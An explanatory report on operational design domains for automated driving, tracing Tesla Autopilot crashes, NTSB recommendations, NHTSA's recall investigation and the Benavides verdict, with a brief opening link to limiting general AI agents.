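# Automated vehicles and their declared operating domains: what the crashes show, and what they imply for limiting general AI agents

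## What is an operational design domain, and what counts as leaving it?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which a maker has designed a driving system, including the types of road, the area, the range of speeds, the weather and the time of day. One system may work only in slow motorway traffic and fair weather, another only in the centre of one city. Makers declare these conditions in owner's manuals, permit applications and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the road. Drivers, passengers and regulators start from that declaration when they decide where to trust the vehicle.

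Declaring an operational design domain does not by itself keep a car inside it. A system in the car, or a person in or near it, has to detect that the conditions have changed and then act. An AI agent is a system built on a general model that uses tools, over many steps, to pursue a goal a person has given it. It may send messages, change files or run software. Its maker can also state what it is for, but that statement alone does not confine it either.

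### The levels, and who must act at the limit

Who has to notice that a vehicle has left its ODD, and who has to act, depends on how much of the driving the machine does. The usual terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an engineering association, prepared jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its six levels specify how the human and the machine divide what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination and the time of travel. The levels also specify who handles the fallback, which is the response required after a serious failure or when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

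| Level and SAE's name | What the system does while on | Who watches the road | Who acts at the limit | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most, brief emergency help | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | The whole driving task | System | A person, at the system's request | Limited |
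| 4, high driving automation | The whole task and the fallback | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | The whole task and the fallback | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 2 system, often called driver assistance (although SAE uses that name only for Level 1), steers and controls speed while a human watches the road throughout. The driver has to catch hazards the system cannot recognise and decide, before switching it on, whether the road and weather suit it. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task. According to a short note from SAE International, makers design Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their own ODD and prevent operation outside it, but this does not hold for Levels 1 and 2. A Level 2 car may therefore have a domain declared in its manual but no mechanism that keeps the car within it. Makers can add one,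 because the levels describe only minimum capabilities.

As a Level 3 system nears its limit, it issues a request for the person in the driver's seat to take over, and keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. That person need not have been watching the road but must be ready to respond. A Level 4 system may alert a passenger, but its safety cannot depend on the passenger's response. In SAE's example, the user of a motorway feature is asleep when the motorway ends, so the system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition without help.

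A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on what has failed and where the vehicle is, it may mean returning to a depot, pulling off the road or, despite the name, stopping in the current lane. Designers have to weigh the risk of continuing against the risks of pulling over and of stopping in place, and the result depends on how accurately the system assesses its situation. If the ADS itself has failed, the vehicle may only be able to stop in its path, which SAE treats as a separate function called a failure mitigation strategy.

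The maker assigns a feature's level according to what it intends the feature to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still formally counts as the person ready to take over. A test car that its maker intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while an employee sits at the wheel to catch its mistakes, as one did in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

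### What goes into a domain

SAE International's definition of the ODD covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as road or traffic characteristics that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port along a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Makers often enforce the geographical limits with a geofence, a software rule that allows the system to operate only in mapped places. Each automated driving feature has a single ODD and works as designed only when all of its conditions hold, so the vehicle is outside the ODD if any one of them fails.

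ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard for specifying ODDs, groups the conditions under three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in place: zones such as school areas and ports, the type and geometry of the road, lane markings, signs, road edges and surfaces, junctions, and temporary structures. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light, and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

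Under ISO's drafting rules, a maker who names a general attribute includes everything that falls under it, so "rain" without a qualifier includes a cloudburst. If the system can cope only with light rain, the maker has to give a figure, such as ISO's example of less than 2.5 mm an hour. Likewise, a maker who names a zone includes everything inside it except what the text explicitly excludes.

Richard Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, gives two technical reasons for limiting an ODD. Cameras and perception software may work poorly in some conditions, such as bright, low sun, and the vehicle may handle unreliably in others, such as ice. SAE International adds in a footnote that revenue and risk management can also shape an ODD. The system may therefore be able to drive well on some roads outside its declared domain.

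### Declaration, present conditions and competence

The opposite mismatch, in which the declared domain includes conditions the system cannot handle, is more dangerous. Recognizing it requires distinguishing between the declared domain, the conditions around the car at a given moment, and the conditions the system can handle.

The declared operational design domain (ODD) is a written description. ISO calls the actual conditions in the vehicle's immediate vicinity the "current operational domain". Monitoring means comparing those conditions with the written description, early enough to leave time for an orderly exit. ISO calls the real-world conditions of the place where the vehicle will work the "target operational domain", and accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur there.

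Competence is harder to determine. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, in *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020), argues that a third party cannot work out a vehicle's complete ODD by testing the vehicle, so its maker must describe it. But makers know only statistically what the system can handle, because its object-recognition software has learned from examples and will always make some errors. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show that measured accuracy depends on the mix of animals in the test. A tester using 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one using 900 of dogs and 100 of cats measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of roughly three dogs to every four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

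The same sum applies to driving, so a system can have an excellent average across its domain and still fail every time in one type of situation. If situations of type *i* make up a share *pᵢ* of all driving, and the system handles them correctly at a rate *aᵢ*, its overall rate is the sum of the products *pᵢaᵢ*. If the system always fails in a situation that makes up one ten-thousandth of the driving, its overall rate falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

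The declaration is also starting to matter in regulation. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems, which relies on a safety case from the manufacturer, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). While the guidance was in draft, SAE proposed in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that a limitation in the system should count as an unreasonable risk only where it poses one "within the declared ODD". Under that wording, a manufacturer that declares a wider ODD would be responsible for more of its system's limitations. A narrow declaration also carries a risk, since Hawkins warns that conditions missing from the ODD may be left out of the safety assessment entirely and later become unanticipated hazards.

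### A small domain, worked through

Hawkins asks makers to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A hypothetical motorway feature with a domain of four conditions illustrates how much detection involves. The speed and rain limits are ISO's illustrations. The light limit is based on the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's list of outdoor light levels, which gives about 107 lux for a very dark day and about 11 lux for twilight.

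| Condition | Limit | Wet afternoon | Heavier rain | Clear morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Motorway on the maker's map | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Speed | Up to 70 km/h dry, 40 km/h in rain | 60 km/h: fails | 40 km/h: passes | 65 km/h: passes |
| Rain | Under 2.5 mm an hour | 1 mm: passes | 3 mm: fails | None: passes |
| Light | At least 100 lux | 1,000 lux: passes | 150 lux: passes | 10,000 lux: passes |

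On the wet afternoon, the car is outside its domain at 60 km/h, although the rain is light enough and that speed would be acceptable on a dry road. The car can detect and correct this breach by itself. It measures its own speed, a windscreen sensor can detect rain, and slowing to 40 km/h puts it back inside. Another sensor can measure the light. The car identifies the road type by matching its satellite position against a map, which works until a road crew changes something that the map does not yet show.

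An ordinary car cannot measure the heavier rain directly, because it carries no rain gauge. The Consortium asks makers to define a Level 4 domain in terms that the system can identify or infer. But it explains that "moderate rain" in an ODD stands for how much the water obscures the sensors, and doesn't imply that the car monitors rainfall. The phrase is meant to give people a reasonable idea of when the service will be available. The system might infer from degraded camera images that it is near the limit, or a control centre might send it weather data. If the feature is Level 2, the driver has to judge the rain, and cannot distinguish 2 mm an hour from 3 by looking through the windscreen.

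On the clear morning, the road, speed, rain and light all meet the domain's conditions. Some way ahead, people are walking along the carriageway away from a broken-down van. The domain doesn't mention pedestrians, and because the mapped motorway is a zone with no exclusions, ISO's rule counts their presence as within the domain. The four condition checks therefore won't prompt the car to hand over control or stop. The pedestrians' safety depends on the software recognising people on a motorway and braking for them, or on a human who happens to be looking.

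In practice, even clear limits are applied with some tolerance. SAE International does not count every brief change in conditions as an exit. A Level 3 feature that needs visible lane lines may continue over a short stretch where they have faded, using its map and the vehicle in front, and request help only if the gap lasts longer. ISO lets a maker write a similar tolerance into the ODD, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. A system performing its fallback may also run outside its ODD for a time, because it still has to get the car to a place where it can stop.

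### Three kinds of failure

Use outside the domain means that the system is turned on, or stays on, in conditions that the declared domain excludes, like the invented feature in the heavier rain. This is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a system went beyond its limits. Some drivers who crashed while using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had it on in places outside its stated domain. A software lock can prevent such use if the car can detect the excluded condition.

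A car can crash without being misused if its declared domain includes situations that the maker did not build the system to handle, such as people on foot on the motorway. Uber's test car, for example, was on its approved route when it crashed in Tempe. Enforcing the boundary more strictly would not help in such cases, because the car is already inside it. The maker has to improve the system or shrink the domain.

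In an unplanned state inside the domain, the place, speed and weather are within the limits, but the vehicle is in a situation its designers did not plan for. Suppose a lorry has shunted the car sideways across two lanes, and the software has to choose how to stop while mistaken about where the car is. A Cruise robotaxi was within its San Francisco service area when it dragged a pedestrian after it had already stopped. An unplanned state is not always easy to distinguish from a domain wider than competence, because a designer who overlooked a state has also, in a sense, declared too much. The main difference is that a domain wider than competence includes things on the road that the system cannot recognise or respond to, whereas an unplanned state exposes a gap in what the system does once something has happened to the vehicle itself.

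In two of the best-known crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco, the vehicles were within their declared limits, so a better geofence would not have prevented either one.

Much of the public record of these crashes comes from two US federal bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the causes of accidents and recommends improvements, but it cannot make anyone adopt them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. Requirements have to come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as Fleet Management Weekly has pointed out. NHTSA sets vehicle standards, investigates defects and can compel recalls. The federal statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, lets the NTSB choose which highway accidents it investigates, so its reports describe a few crashes in detail but are a poor guide to how often each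 kind of failure occurs.

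## Why could drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for?

Tesla told drivers where to use Autopilot but did not build the software to prevent its use elsewhere. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with a steering function called Autosteer. In the owner's manual, Tesla reserved Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles join and leave only by ramps, but drivers could switch it on almost anywhere the car detected lane markings. Two men in Florida died, almost three years apart, when their cars ran under trucks crossing highways that had no ramps.

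### Williston, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a man driving a Tesla Model S across Florida was in a collision on US Highway 27A near Williston. The road resembles a motorway, with two lanes in each direction, a 60-foot median and a speed limit of 65 mph. But local roads meet it at ordinary junctions, and traffic turning left has to cross the oncoming lanes. The weather was clear and the road dry. Federal investigators reconstructed the trip from data stored in the car (NTSB, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017).

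Tesla's manual was not quite consistent about which roads were suitable. One warning described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", while another passage specified "freeways and highways where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". US-27A clearly did not fit the second, narrower description. But Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, pointed out in a statement attached to the report that a driver could reasonably have thought a US Highway counted as a highway under the first. The investigators took the narrower view and concluded that the man had used Autopilot on roads Tesla had not designed it for.

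The NTSB distinguished between hard constraints, which the software imposed, and soft constraints, which were only advice. The type of road was a soft constraint, but the software did impose other limits. The driver had to fasten the seat belt before Autopilot would start. If the car could not detect the speed limit, the software capped the cruising speed at 45 mph. If the driver ignored a whole series of alerts to hold the wheel, the car would stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

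Tesla had the means to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. The car identified the road from its satellite position, commercial map data and the speed signs its camera could read, but the software used this information to limit speed, not to decide whether Autopilot could run. Earlier in the trip, the man had driven along State Road 24, which has no central divider. The software classed that road as "non-preferred" and allowed up to 5 mph over the speed limit. It classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph.

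These categories did not match the manual. The software counted a road as preferred if it had a central divider, whereas the manual's narrower wording required ramps, and US-27A had a divider but no ramps. If Tesla had disabled Autopilot on non-preferred roads, the man would have lost it on State Road 24 but could have switched it on again on US-27A, where he died. An effective lock would have had to depend on whether vehicles could enter the road only by ramps, because ramps keep trucks from turning across a car's path.

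Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. Tesla gauged the driver's attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel, which the car detected seven times, for 25 seconds in total. Above 45 mph, the first alert appeared after one to five minutes without detected force. During the trip, the car displayed seven visual alerts and sounded six chimes, but never reached the second, louder chime. Touching the wheel restarted the alert sequence. The longest hands-off period between alerts lasted nearly six minutes.

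About six minutes before the crash, the man slowed almost to a stop and took over the driving, then switched Autosteer back on along an undivided stretch of US-27A. His last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph. A truck coming the other way then turned left across his lanes. The investigators calculated a line of sight of 1,132 feet, so with the car travelling at 74 mph, each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other and react. The truck driver did not yield, and the man neither braked nor steered away. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof.

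Nothing in the data indicates that the car detected the truck. Its collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on, but Tesla had designed them for vehicles travelling ahead in the same lane. None of the other makers that NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. The restriction to limited-access roads therefore made up for the car's inability to brake for crossing traffic.

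The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed to that overreliance by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The NTSB could not establish why he was inattentive, but concluded that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not follow it. Hart said in his statement that neither would be unusual, since very few owners read the manual and those impressed by a car may experiment to test its limits. He also objected to the name "Autopilot" because airline pilots know that they still have work to do when an autopilot is on, but ordinary drivers may not.

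### Delray Beach and Mountain View

In September 2016, Tesla updated the software to shorten the permitted hands-off periods and disable Autosteer temporarily after three alerts. The type of road now affected how soon an alert appeared, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, when a truck leaving a farm failed to stop at a stop sign and began to cross the highway at about 11 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the car's driver took no action to avoid the truck. The car went under the trailer, lost its roof and coasted another 1,680 feet, and the driver died. Levin (2019), in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*, reported from the preliminary findings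 that Autopilot was on and that the driver had apparently not steered in the last eight seconds before the crash.

About 34 junctions and private driveways open onto that five-mile stretch of road, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). Tesla concluded that Autopilot had not treated the truck as a threat because the company had designed it for limited-access highways, where crossing traffic is not an issue. Tesla's software had nevertheless allowed Autopilot to run on this road, outside that domain.

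The NTSB was more direct than it had been about the Williston crash. It listed "the company's failure to limit the use of the system" to suitable conditions as a contributing cause, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers impose such limits.

A lock based on road type would not have prevented the crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. A Tesla Model X was on US-101, a multi-lane highway with exit ramps, when Autopilot steered it into the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit. It hit a barrier at about 71 mph and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to the system's limitations and to the driver's overreliance and distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It also criticises Tesla's ineffective monitoring of his attention. The Nation (Thailand)'s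 *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that he had told relatives the car had made the same error at the same place several times. Tesla had recommended Autopilot for this kind of road, so the crash is closer to a case of a declared domain that exceeded the system's abilities than to a case of use outside that domain.

### Who decides where the system may run?

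After Williston, the NTSB made two recommendations to Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, which all make Level 2 systems. In H-17-41, it asked them to add safeguards that limit each system to the conditions it was designed for. Such safeguards would have kept Autopilot off on the highways at Williston and Delray Beach. In H-17-42, it asked them to find better ways of sensing whether the driver is paying attention, because a hand on the wheel is a poor sign of where the driver is looking. This second recommendation is the relevant one for the Mountain View crash.

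By September 2019, the NTSB had rated the other carmakers' handling of its recommendations as acceptable but was still waiting for Tesla's response, Fortune (2019) reported. In February 2020, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, complained that Tesla had not replied in 881 days, although the board asks for a reply within 90. In October 2021, a later chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the other five carmakers had described what they would do but Tesla "did not officially respond", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. She also objected that Tesla was testing newer software on public roads without first fixing the design shortcomings that had allowed three fatal crashes, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*.

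Tesla had told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The NTSB (2021) quoted this view in a letter of 1 February 2021 about NHTSA's plans for regulating automated driving.

There are good arguments for this position. SAE also leaves that judgement to the driver at Level 2, and drivers already decide when to use ordinary cruise control. Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, and a driver who is watching the road can see a crossing truck whether or not the software does. On this view, inattention caused the crashes at Williston and Delray Beach, and a lock would have addressed only where the drivers were inattentive. Tesla can also improve its safeguards on cars it has already sold, and it cited such updates in a statement that Consumer Reports published.

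Blocking Autopilot by road type would prevent misuse, but it could also take away useful help. On a long rural highway with few junctions, an attentive driver may benefit from a system that keeps the car in its lane and brakes for slower traffic. Nobody could say in 2017 how large that benefit was. The NTSB concluded that working out the safety effects would require reliable information about which systems were on the road and how many miles people drove with them on. Its case for H-17-41 therefore depended on how the crash happened, not on a comparison of crash rates with and without a block.

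In its 2021 letter, the NTSB replied that SAE treats a Level 2 system's ODD as limited, whatever the driver's role, and that cars can already tell whether a road falls within it. It had argued in 2017 that operating limits matter as much at Level 2 as at higher levels, because Level 2 systems have more design limitations. Tesla's position also seems inconsistent with its own manual, since a maker that leaves the choice of road entirely to the driver has no reason to specify roads with ramps.

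A more practical weakness is that drivers can choose suitable roads only if they know what the system cannot do. The driver at Williston would have needed to know that the car might not recognise a truck crossing in front of it. The car gave him little reason to suspect this, since its software treated US-27A as a preferred road. Even knowing might not have been enough, because the driver at Mountain View knew where his car had gone wrong before and still wasn't watching when it did so again. Tesla's argument holds for attentive, well-informed drivers, but people are bad at monitoring a machine that usually works.

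The NTSB also blamed NHTSA. NHTSA had answered that it had no plans to develop a method of checking manufacturers' safeguards, and would use its enforcement powers if it found incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". The NTSB called this approach misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur. It would also have missed the problem at Williston, where Autopilot performed as designed but on a road it was not designed for. The NTSB said the Delray Beach crash happened because of Tesla's lack of safeguards and NHTSA's inaction. Those failures probably explain why Autopilot was in use on that road, though nobody can know whether the driver would have seen the truck if he had been steering. NHTSA later opened a broader investigation, after which Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 covering every model with Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding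 EA22002* (2024). The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives no closing date for recommendation H-17-42.

### Key Largo and the Benavides trial

Less than two months after the Delray Beach crash, another crash in Florida led to a lawsuit in which a jury had to consider whether Tesla should have locked Autopilot to certain roads. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and went through a junction at about 62 mph, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, according to the court opinion in Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

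Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. According to Fortune's (2025) report on the trial's opening, their lawyers argued that the company should have used a geofence to confine Autopilot to the big roads it was designed for, which would have excluded the rural road in Key Largo. They also said that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe but failed to warn McGee, and they faulted the car for having neither a camera to monitor the driver nor automatic braking for hazards outside its lane.

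Tesla's marketing was also part of the case. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the name Autopilot showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Michigan Public (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* quotes a video's claim that the person at the wheel was "not doing anything" and that the car was driving itself. The footage later turned out to be staged. Such claims affect the argument over who sets the domain, because a driver expected to choose suitable roads may have learned more from the advertising than from the manual.

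On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla partly responsible. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis from the defence side, describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold the company liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The jurors put most of the blame on McGee (Fortune, 2025) but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including about $43 million for its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

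Tesla disputed the total as well as the verdict. It said a pre-trial agreement capped punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, which would make them about $129 million and the total about $172 million. The plaintiffs replied that the multiple applied to all the compensation, including the part attributed to McGee, and that the jury's figure should therefore stand. Tesla also asked the court to throw out the award, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up Musk. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

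The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three trade associations argue for Tesla on appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Florida courts ask whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. They judge the design by the state of the art when the maker built the product. The Chamber argues that geofences and driver-monitoring cameras were not standard in 2019, so consumers would not have expected them. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that don't exist and cause other collisions. If makers have to pay whenever a reckless driver misuses a new safety feature, they may stop offering such features.

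McGee was pressing the accelerator, and so overriding Autopilot's control of the speed, when he ran a stop sign. A geofence would have prevented the crash only if he would have kept his eyes on the road without Autopilot, which is less certain than the effect a lock on Autopilot would have had at Williston. The claim about the state of the art is weaker than the argument about McGee's driving. The NTSB had asked Tesla in September 2017 to restrict Autopilot by operating conditions, and the same report described a 2018 Cadillac with a camera that tracked the driver's head. Tesla therefore had notice of the problem, and at least one competitor had a partial remedy, though this doesn't show that such features were common. The Chamber's warning about phantom braking concerns automatic braking, so it isn't relevant to a geofence.

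The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla, and Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The court could reduce the $200 million in punitive damages without overturning the jury's finding that Tesla shares responsibility for the crash.

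## Do warnings, recalls and geofences keep driver assistance within its limits?

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars. The new software warned drivers more firmly but still let them use Autopilot away from the highways it was designed for. Ford and General Motors prevent this by using geofences to restrict hands-free driving to mapped roads. But in 2024, two Fords driving hands-free on permitted roads hit stopped cars, killing three people. Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has no limit by road type, so it depends more heavily on what its cameras can see.

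### From 956 crashes to 467

NHTSA's investigation started with eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. In June 2022, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA22002), the stage that typically precedes a recall. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), they excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient evidence or another vehicle's fault, which left 467.

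| How NHTSA classed the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| **Kept in the analysis** | **467** | **13** |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or unrelated | 81 | 7 |
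| Test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **All crashes reviewed** | **956** | **29** |

The frontal crashes were the deadliest, with 14 deaths. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of these crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could check the driver's reaction, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before the crash. One of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, closely resembled the one at Williston seven years earlier. A Model Y travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer that an attentive driver could have seen in time.

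When a car lost grip, it usually left its lane almost at once and often hit a barrier. NHTSA noted that Tesla's recommendations excluded such slippery conditions, so these cars were being used outside the domain. The excluded condition was the state of the road surface, so a lock based on road type would not have prevented these crashes on a wet motorway.

Drivers also cancelled the automatic steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough switched it off, but the cruise control stayed on and held the car's speed. Some drivers apparently did not notice that they now had to steer. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA examined in detail, the car crashed within five seconds of the override.

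NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was easy to switch on and took over much of the driving, but only weakly checked whether drivers were paying attention. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Misuse that Tesla could have foreseen appears to have played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The drivers in the crashes had met Tesla's own monitoring criteria, so the monitoring could not have been enough to keep them attentive.

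NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA shared Christopher Hart's objection to the name "Autopilot" and noted that other makers tended to use words such as "assist".

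The review cannot show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. That would require the number of miles driven with and without Autopilot, on similar roads and in similar weather. The 467 crashes also leave out any that Autopilot prevented, so it could have prevented more crashes than it contributed to. Many people who crash while driving manually are inattentive too, and NHTSA published no matching sample of those crashes.

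Even the count of crashes is incomplete. Tesla's cars mostly report a crash over the mobile network if it sets off an airbag or another explosive safety device, and in 2021 only 18% of crashes reported to US police set off an airbag. Most of the other makers NHTSA asked relied on customers to report crashes. NHTSA avoided a simple comparison of totals, which would partly have measured how each company learns of crashes. It relied instead on how the crashes happened, which is good evidence that drivers had stopped paying attention but weak evidence of the overall risk. The published counts are also not broken down by road type, so they do not show how many of the 467 crashes a lock like the one the NTSB wanted might have prevented.

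### What the recall changed

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars and estimates that all of them had the defect. Tesla described the defect as controls whose prominence and scope "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but agreed to a voluntary recall to resolve the investigation. Tesla sent the new software over the air, so owners did not need to visit a garage.

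The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) matches to the problems they were meant to solve.

| Problem | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that Autosteer is off | A single pull of the stalk can start Autopilot, and overriding the steering then cancels the cruise control too | Off by default on cars already sold; drivers can switch it on or off |
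| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as lights | Autopilot still works there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
| Drivers stop paying attention during the trip | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | Applies only after repeated lapses |
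| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the central screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The single pull was the only part NHTSA identified as optional. It addressed the accidental cancellations, because a car that loses its cruise control slows noticeably, which alerts the driver. But owners of existing cars had to find the setting in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving.

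The second change came closest to the NTSB's recommendation but still fell short of it. NHTSA listed the problem as "Autopilot can be engaged off-highway", yet drivers could still engage it there after the remedy, which tightened the checks only near traffic controls. At Delray Beach, the stop sign was for the truck leaving the farm, so the stricter checks might not have applied to the Tesla.

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to check whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all three types of crash continued after the update.

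These figures do not show that the recall failed. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same types in roughly the year to August 2023, so 20 in four and a half months might suggest an improvement. But the later count was preliminary and included only cars with the remedy installed. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage with and without Autopilot before the recall, and weekly mileage afterwards. Those figures would allow a before-and-after comparison, although the mix of roads would still affect it.

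The agency's own tests were less encouraging. With the cabin camera obscured, its testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the driver warnings began. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall, one to reduce crashes caused by aquaplaning and another to address high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes, and why the sensitivity of the start-up monitoring had changed. Because a manufacturer can use over-the-air updates to loosen limits as well as tighten them, regulators have to check later versions of the software as well as the one first installed.

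By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the software remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is very high, but it doesn't measure how drivers behaved afterwards. It is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion on the remedy's effectiveness.

### Hands-free driving on mapped highways

General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads the maker has mapped. Each uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead. Unlike the recalled version of Autopilot, they do not let the driver decide where hands-free driving is suitable.

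Ford's geofence limits where drivers can let go of the wheel, but not where the car can steer and control its speed for them. Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph in what Ford calls Blue Zones. These are highways with entrance and exit ramps for which Ford has detailed maps and that meet limits on lane width and curvature. The car also has a version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel, which works at up to 113 mph and isn't restricted by road type. It can run on most roads with suitable lane markings, presumably including highways like those at Williston and Delray Beach.

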